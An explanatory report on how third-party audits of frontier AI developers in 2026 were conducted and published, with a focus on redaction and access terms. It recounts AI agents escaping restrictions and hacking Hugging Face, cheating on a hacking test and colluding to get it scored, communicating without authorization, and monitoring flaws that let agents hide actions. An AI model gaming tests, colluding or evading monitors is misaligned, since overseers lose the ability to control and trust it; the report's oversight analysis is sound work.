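# Publishing the Results of Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Developers

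## What a third-party audit produces and who can see it

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The best known are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count any general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation, the evaluator, examines the developer's safety claims, systems or practices with access to non-public information. The evaluator's findings usually exist in two versions. The full report goes to the developer, and sometimes to its board or a regulator. The public report is a redacted or summarised version.

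Brundage and colleagues argue that developers cannot publish everything and leave outsiders to judge, because many safety details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives developers three reasons of their own to let outside assessors in: they can confirm a safety claim, add independence of method and supplement the company's expertise.

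Much of this work concerns the model's behaviour, such as whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack or whether it deceives its users. Evaluators also examine how the developer uses its own models internally, since staff now give them coding, research and even safety work, sometimes long before public release. They assess security too, above all the protection of user data and of the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Decision-making is harder to see from outside. Evaluators want to know who in the company declares a model safe, on what evidence, and whether the meetings where this happens follow the written procedure.

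### Kinds of audit

In a model evaluation, the evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and analyses the responses, usually remotely and in the few days before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, 20 or more business days are often necessary. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether the results hold outside the settings tested.

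A review of a risk report starts from the developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports that argument, and may see material the developer left out, but does not build a separate case. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that has done much of the work so far, has published five of these reviews since October 2025, all concerning Anthropic, according to the list in METR's *Updates*.

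*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which the assessor has employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically in the developer's offices. It dates the first to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). The staff member found that changing a single setting made an agent's activity much less likely to be monitored, a flaw that METR thought would be very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

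A compliance audit is narrower and checks only whether the company did what a law, or its own published policy, requires. Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the statute. A company could pass such an audit while running a risk that the law or policy does not cover.

Real engagements mix these types. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR added what it had learned from the embedded work at Anthropic. Evaluators and outsiders also disagree about what counts as an audit. In *Clarifying METR’s auditing role*, METR declined to call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude audits, describing it instead as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under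 non-disclosure agreements.

At that stage, outsiders often saw only a few paragraphs about an evaluator's work in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, METR's evaluation appeared both in OpenAI's system card and in a separate METR report, and Lucas Sato of METR publicly listed what the separate report left out. Reviews of risk reports followed that autumn, and embedded work followed the next spring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their restrictions during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access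 to his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar commitment to employee-like access. At the end of that month, six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But by mid-October, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the outsiders could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

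### From a finding to a public report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

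METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why that sentence was wrong. Five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic went back to all five, and it disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. The finding is small and did not change METR's agreement that the risk was very low, but METR documented the process in enough detail for readers to see how the finding came to be published.

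Before an audit starts, either side can refuse it or hold out for better terms. Developers tend to have more bargaining power at this stage because they choose the evaluator and often set the scope, as OpenAI did when it fixed the dates that the Hugging Face investigation would cover. Anthropic and METR had a mutual non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic review the text before publication and redact sensitive information. Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR could say throughout that a review was under way, and could indicate whether anything had been redacted.

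**Evidence.** On 6 March, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement to the risk report and opened a shared channel for questions. At this stage, a developer can prevent a finding without anyone noticing by withholding the document that would lead to it. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees, so it could say little more than that it had no reason to suspect strong pressure on them.

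**Private report.** METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, before publishing its review. Charnock and colleagues assume that in embedded assessments, too, the developer's relevant staff will receive the full findings before the public sees anything. This order gives the developer time to fix a weakness before attackers can read about it, and to prepare its objections.

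The developer can then **check the report for errors**. If the evaluator has editorial control, meaning the power to decide the report's conclusions and wording, it decides which of the developer's objections to accept. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a change corrects a fact or softens a judgement. After feedback from OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, METR corrected errors and also changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. It acknowledged a worry that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

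Anthropic made the error in the survey case. On 27 April METR delivered two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood and one that assumed corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The second version no longer lists the misreported survey as an open issue. In its summary, METR says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. A footnote adds that this assumes a correction, and an appendix gives the full account. Nobody had suppressed the error, but a reader who stopped at the summary would miss it.

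**Redaction.** The developer can remove information from the public version, within the limits set by the contract. Some contracts set hardly any limits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. The evaluator's main protection is a redaction statement, a public note on whether anything is missing and whether the conclusions depended on it. For the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato listed the omissions, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and stated that none affected the conclusions. Anthropic redacted nothing from the survey review.

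The review came out on 8 May, nine weeks after the first documents were shared. Anthropic could have blocked publication at any time before then. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar exit clause for embedded assessments, which would let the developer block the findings but would still make the audit's purpose and dates public. Anthropic has since changed its terms, at least for METR. In October 2026, according to Reuters, the company said it could no longer veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It also said it could require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the withheld information.

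The developer decides how to respond to an audit's findings. Charnock and colleagues want it to publish which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects the others. They also want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board. They found no such escalation route in METR's public account of the March pilot at Anthropic, although Anthropic fixed one bug within a day during the pilot. Without such a route, an evaluator whose finding goes unanswered can raise it again in the next review, if there is one.

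### Four levels of public disclosure

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four things the public might get at the end of this path.

| Level | What a reader can learn | What a reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | That an audit took place at all |
| A statement that the audit took place | The developer, the purpose and the dates | What the evaluator found, and whether the developer dealt with it |
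| A summary report | The scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Whether the evidence bears the findings out |
| A detailed report | The methods, specific findings, supporting evidence and open questions | Whatever the developer redacted |

Announcing an audit without publishing its results can do harm, because people may assume the results were good. Charnock and colleagues call this a false sense of security. When developers do not disclose audits at all, outsiders cannot tell how many took place. If developers can keep unfavourable audits secret, the published ones will give a more favourable picture than all the audits together would.

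The contract can also change an audit's level of disclosure after the work has begun. An exit clause would replace a planned report with a statement that the audit took place. The pilot behind the METR report on four developers went further and allowed each company to withdraw silently at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew.

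### Who needs the findings

Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and summaries or redacted versions to everyone else. Those other readers also differ considerably in what they need.

Most members of the public need a plainly worded conclusion and a few facts that help them decide whether to believe it, such as who chose the evaluator, what the evaluator could not see and whether the developer could have blocked the report. A business customer needs to know whether the conclusion applies to the version of the system it uses. Developers constantly change models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds.

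An insurer has to price the risk, so it needs results it can compare between companies and over time. Charnock and colleagues suggest a standard rating for this purpose where audits are similar enough in scope and method. However, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four developers in its report on them, and it disclosed that its need for good working relationships influenced the process.

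The board needs the full report, including any weaknesses managers have not fixed and advice they have rejected, because the employee responsible for safety may have reasons to play down a difficult finding, or too little authority to get expensive repairs approved. A regulator needs enough evidence to establish a breach or order a remedy. For serious problems that the company has failed to resolve, Charnock and colleagues envisage a largely unredacted report written for a government body. Developers have some reason to worry about writing so much down, because courts can demand it. A US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on its own data breach.

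Confidentiality also applies within the evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) allows researchers to open transcripts only from models they have permission to work with.

Other developers would benefit most from the technical details of how the evaluator got past a safeguard and what in the design made that possible, because they could then check their own systems for the same weakness. An attacker could use the same details against any developer that has not yet fixed it.

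## What published audit reports have shown and withheld

METR ran or took part in all six main audits that led to public reports in 2026. It worked with Redwood Research on two of them, both at OpenAI. The audits differed in how much METR saw and how much of that it could disclose, and better access did not always lead to better public evidence.

### Two reports in May

The misreported survey answer was only one of METR's objections to the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In its review, published on 8 May, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR thought the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poor framing, and had found in earlier research that such surveys rarely produce accurate estimates easily. Anthropic's argument also covered only full automation. METR pointed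 out that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do the whole job, and that this could be dangerous too.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. Outsiders could look for such reports themselves, so they did not have to rely entirely on METR's word.

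Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the version that assumed corrections. However, METR noted that the risk report itself relied substantially on non-public material, including Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave this material out.

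METR had done more on this point in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk that the same model might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted report and discussed the redactions in its public assessment. Readers can easily miss the difference, since an evaluator can truthfully state that a developer removed nothing from its review even when the developer's own report, on which the review depends, leaves out most of the data.

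The Frontier Risk Report followed on 19 May. METR had examined the four companies' internal models between 16 February and 16 March, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months.

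Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish, but the four companies could not approve or reject this report. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Each company could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself.

METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. However, it disclosed that it had mentioned redactions only when it subjectively judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies had removed several interesting details that supported key claims, and METR did not mark where. It had also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Readers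 must therefore rely on METR's judgement that the missing details don't affect its conclusions, and they cannot tell how many details are missing or which company removed them.

For its next evaluation at OpenAI, METR could no longer post about the results without approval from the company's communications and legal team. In June, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual restrictions, and updated its answers to key questions from the spring pilot.

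### The Hugging Face investigation

The 26 August report concerned a past incident, so the three outside researchers could study what AI agents had actually done. They found that OpenAI's agents had worked out within four hours a general way to cheat on a hacking test. The agents then cooperated for days to get the test's scoring system to accept the cheating. According to METR and Redwood, about 1,200 of the agents, each supposed to be working in isolation, communicated without authorization during the period under investigation.

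OpenAI had limited that period to 7–13 July, and the visit was short. Charnock and colleagues also report that the researchers could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The researchers had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

These constraints matter as much as the redactions, because a redaction statement covers only what the evaluators saw and could not print. If a developer never shows them a set of records, they could still honestly report that no important information is missing from the text. OpenAI could not remove the description of the engagement's scope and terms, which helps readers see such constraints.

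The broad findings are still fairly informative because they concern specific behaviour in a specific week, and an outsider can at least ask whether OpenAI disputes them. Checking the counts or the description of how the agents reasoned would require the underlying records.

### A summary in Anthropic's system card

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card that contained a summary of METR's evaluation. METR had used the model remotely for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research competition and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR tried to determine whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

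METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed or how, whereas a redaction can leave a visible gap, or the evaluator can at least announce it. METR's approval does show that it was willing to stand behind the result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR had stated that its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with any specific threshold in its policies. Both statements can be true, but someone who reads only the first few pages of the system card could easily think that the outside evaluators had confirmed Anthropic's decision.

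By then, METR staff had spent almost six weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on the same question, under a different arrangement. Their findings appeared in November.

### The monitoring pilot at OpenAI

On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the results of another engagement at OpenAI. Each had sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The two researchers worked from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They used company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

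The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the only public evidence for them is OpenAI's statement.

OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, of which the public got only a broad summary, as the parties had agreed. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC story, adds that the pilot was never meant to provide full public transparency about the monitoring system. Withholding the full report is understandable, since it explains how to get past the company's defences.

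The terms on redaction are harder to justify. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI cut anything from a summary that was already short by design, or whether any missing material would change their view of how serious the problems were. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

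This pilot was separate from the Hugging Face investigation, although the same two organisations worked at the same company over the same summer. The Hugging Face team studied what agents had done during one incident, while the two researchers in the pilot spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. The two engagements also had different terms, and METR lists their results as separate publications.

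Publication delays also add to the confusion, since even specialists can have difficulty counting audits whose results are unpublished. Charnock and colleagues, writing after the chief executives' promises in September, describe only two embedded assessments up to that point, the March pilot at Anthropic and the Hugging Face investigation. They do not mention the monitoring pilot, which had ended on 11 August but whose results came out only in late October.

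### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed of the six reports and has the most important redactions. It considers whether AI might greatly speed up research without fully automating it, a possibility METR thought Anthropic had overlooked in February. If that happened, extreme and risky capabilities could appear suddenly, before anyone had prepared for them.

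METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

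METR described the access to internal data as unprecedented. Anthropic shared measurements from different stages of training, including how much computing power each used, and test results for models it had not released. It also shared its analyses of how much AI was accelerating its work and forecasts of how future models would perform.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, but they disagreed about important points. METR was also unsure how far the acceleration extended to broader, less clearly defined work.

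This estimate is a judgement based on all the evidence, an important part of which is a statistical measurement of test scores. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. On this scale, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would have made roughly two years of its earlier progress in the past year.

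The interval leaves out some sources of uncertainty, including the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models might have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic might tune its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

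METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute (the computing power used to train models). It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and did not yet work fully on its own.

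In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with a less advanced model. METR found such answers hard to interpret. They are also hard to reconcile with an overall speed-up of about two times, and METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on similar evidence.

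METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It considered whether Anthropic might run short of data, computing power for training and experiments, or ways to improve its algorithms. METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of several possible bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information. If the finding is right, there is a substantial risk that the pace of progress will increase further.

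### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, has publicly defended that choice.

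METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The report's section on process goes further than a general statement and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR stated that this table and the notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions. Some redactions were difficult even to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

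Such a table improves on the spring report, in which METR did not mark many of the places where companies had removed supporting details. A reader who knows that a certain kind of evidence exists can ask Anthropic for it, or ask another evaluator with access to examine it. But the reader cannot tell from the table how strong the withheld evidence is or which conclusion it supports.

The published material includes the test-score trend with its uncertainty, the staff's reports about their own productivity, and some information about unreleased models. The Indian Express names three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration,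 according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it all together. Another competent group might have read the same data differently. The redactions therefore do more damage than they would if the evidence had an obvious meaning that a trustworthy evaluator could check and report. METR acknowledged that the public could not weigh this evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere and reach its own conclusions, and would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal for such an important question.

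On the same day, METR published a shorter companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models as of 15 July were low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by then. The redaction terms were the same.

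This review shows that the public can learn more when an evaluator sees both the public and private versions of a developer's document. In August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it still considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers than "less than two".

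The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters if a company's policy attaches consequences to a threshold of 2. Anthropic could have redacted the private wording and METR's calculation, since both came from non-public information. It let METR publish them even though they made its own public statement look too confident. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic used its redaction right simply to hide embarrassing findings, but it doesn't show whether all the remaining redactions were necessary.

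### What readers of the November report can still check

The test-score trend is the easiest part to examine. Twelve months at 1.9 times the earlier rate equals about 23 months of progress at that earlier rate, so METR's "two years" fairly describes its own figure. Readers can also see that the result depends on the choice of method and weakens when other developers' models are included.

Outside readers cannot verify the scores of models they have never been able to use, and those scores affect the conclusions. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim there was one sudden jump and no general acceleration. Adding the recent internal models made that claim much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9.

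Outsiders can partly check METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, because Anthropic's policy and METR's estimate of the pace are both public. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the two after reading the report, and thezvi quotes her view that it looks as if Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Someone else might argue that the threshold covers only lasting acceleration caused by AI. Outsiders can follow that dispute quite well, but only if they accept METR's estimate.

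It is much harder to check why the pace increased. METR's confidence that training compute did not cause the acceleration depends on Anthropic's internal figures. METR acknowledges that its 80% figure for AI's share is a guess, and the public evidence for it is mostly staff members' impressions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence because he has seen the internal data, but he works for the company under examination.

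The finding about bottlenecks is the one readers have to accept almost entirely on trust, and it is arguably the most important, because it bears on whether development will get even faster. Outsiders will be able to compare it with events over the following year, as Anthropic releases new models, but that is little help to anyone who has to decide now whether to prepare for faster progress.

### The six audits compared

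| Published in 2026 | Subject | Access and duration | Central finding | Developer's control over the text | What the evaluators could disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Automated research in Anthropic's February risk report | Non-public documents and written questions; nine weeks from first documents to publication | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish it | Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything (it had not) |
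| 19 May | Internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models, raw reasoning and company information; 16 February to 16 March | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones | Each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Redactions, but they mentioned only those they thought highly relevant |
| 26 August | OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident | Six days on site; no chance to question the model involved | Agents cooperated for days to cheat on a test | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the agreed description of scope and terms | The scope and terms of the engagement |
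| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Remote use of the model for 10 business days | Anthropic called external findings consistent with no sustained doubling due to AI | Anthropic could edit the summary; METR signed off | That Anthropic had the chance to edit |
| 22 October | OpenAI's internal agent monitoring | Code, documents and some staff; 21 July to 11 August | Several new vulnerabilities; fixes unverified | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Not the redactions |
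| 5 November | Acceleration of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews; 12 August to 29 October | Progress about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | That redactions took place, and which findings depended on them |

The biggest change during the year was in access. In the spring, METR was still working out what it could conclude from a small staff survey, but by the autumn it could examine the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models and the company's own forecasts. Evaluators also became better able to study what happens inside a company as well as how a finished model behaves.

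Publication sometimes became faster too. The four-company report appeared about nine weeks after its assessment period ended, and the summary of the monitoring pilot appeared about ten weeks after the researchers finished. METR published the November assessment one week after its work at Anthropic ended.

METR's right to disclose redactions depended on what each developer agreed to for each piece of work, and it did not improve steadily over time. METR could mention redactions in its May and November reports, but not in the October summary of its OpenAI pilot. The order of publication is slightly misleading, because the pilot ended on 11 August, the day before METR began the November assessment. OpenAI had also taken part in the May report, so its terms for the pilot were stricter on this point than those it had accepted a few months earlier.

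More access also gave developers more to redact. The 8 May review had no redactions, but METR had fairly little evidence to publish. In November METR had far more, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Readers still learned more about the pace of research inside a frontier developer from the November report than from the May review, but they also had to take more on trust.

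All six audits depended on the developers' willingness to take part. METR lists some evaluations as done without company involvement, but all of those date from 2025 and concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can test public models on its own, but it needs an invitation to examine a company's unreleased models, staff or monitoring. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one reason to please a developer, but METR still needs the developer's permission for another audit.

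Anthropic could still redact anything non-public from the two November reports. The narrower redaction terms it described in October did not apply to them. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that this work had begun well before Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators and was separate from that commitment.

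## The case for publishing the evidence

Readers of METR's November assessment had to take its finding about bottlenecks largely on trust. Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published six weeks earlier, argues that evaluators should ask this of readers as rarely as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in her own name.

### Why a verdict needs its evidence

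Cotra's argument starts from how young the science is. Researchers have no settled way to measure loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems will undermine human control or seize it outright. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the benchmarks. She also thinks nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly start to improve themselves much faster.

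Cotra finds developers' claims about loss of control far too general to verify or disprove in the way a financial auditor can check a company's reported cash balance against the bank's records. She also says no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Evaluators therefore have to choose the questions, decide what would count as evidence and weigh what they find. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same material. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell how much of it rests on the evidence and how much on the evaluators' judgement.

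Cotra concludes that the field needs new evidence more than verification of existing claims. Evaluators would form hypotheses about risk, look for many ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, which she calls evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. For example, the reported result of Anthropic's staff survey seemed conclusive until METR published how many people had first answered differently.

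Her longer-term aim is a set of technical standards for every developer in every country. To write them, people need to agree on how large the risk is now, what companies do about it and how well that works. A published verdict that one company's risk is low does little to help them agree, because a regulator or competitor cannot tell from it which of the company's practices made the risk low, or whether the company was lucky.

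Other evaluators put more weight on claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days after Cotra's essay, proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo is concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. It now has a chance to try the approach. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) (he is the blogger thezvi), OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, and a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims:

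- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much more precise than a statement that risk is very low, so Apollo has partly answered Cotra's complaint. But the first three assert that something is absent. Apollo could refute any of them with one good counterexample but can support them only by searching hard and finding nothing. How reassuring that is depends on where the team looked, with what tools and for how long. Readers of a claim-based audit therefore need the evidence about as much as readers of the open-ended investigations Cotra prefers.

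METR's next assessment at OpenAI is closer to her model. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards an AI system for success), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to give.

### What evaluators should be able to publish

Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for embedded assessments. They want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the scope of the work, the findings and their supporting evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would have only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator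 would also state whether any redactions were material to the conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues want both sides to agree on these terms before the work starts. Once an evaluator has found something embarrassing, the developer has a much stronger reason to bargain over what counts as sensitive. They also propose that developers give evaluators any additional information they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, which the developer should explain. This would help with evidence the evaluator never sees, which a redaction statement doesn't cover. Letting the evaluator publish the refusals would help readers too.

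A quarterly schedule is demanding. METR needed about eleven weeks for its November assessment, which covered one question at one company. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously and to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. They expect this to eventually require several evaluation organisations. Money may be less of an obstacle than skilled staff, at least for METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

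Evaluators have begun to ask for shared standards for assessments. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for their credibility. After its spring pilot with four companies, METR said that future assessments, whether its own or others', should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

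Anthropic's current terms for METR come fairly close to these proposals. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can now require METR to redact only limited areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

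It is not yet clear how narrow these limits are. Anthropic's announcement lists information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. If the company can redact such information as well, readers may again be unable to check conclusions like METR's view that extra computing power did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's research.

METR is also the only evaluator on these terms so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, describes a system with three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. A system card may list all of them as outside evaluators, so Anthropic would help readers by stating each one's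 right to publish next to its name.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Cotra is right, the evidence is more useful than the conclusions, since an expert with good evidence can reach a conclusion without Apollo's help but cannot work out the evidence from Apollo's conclusion.

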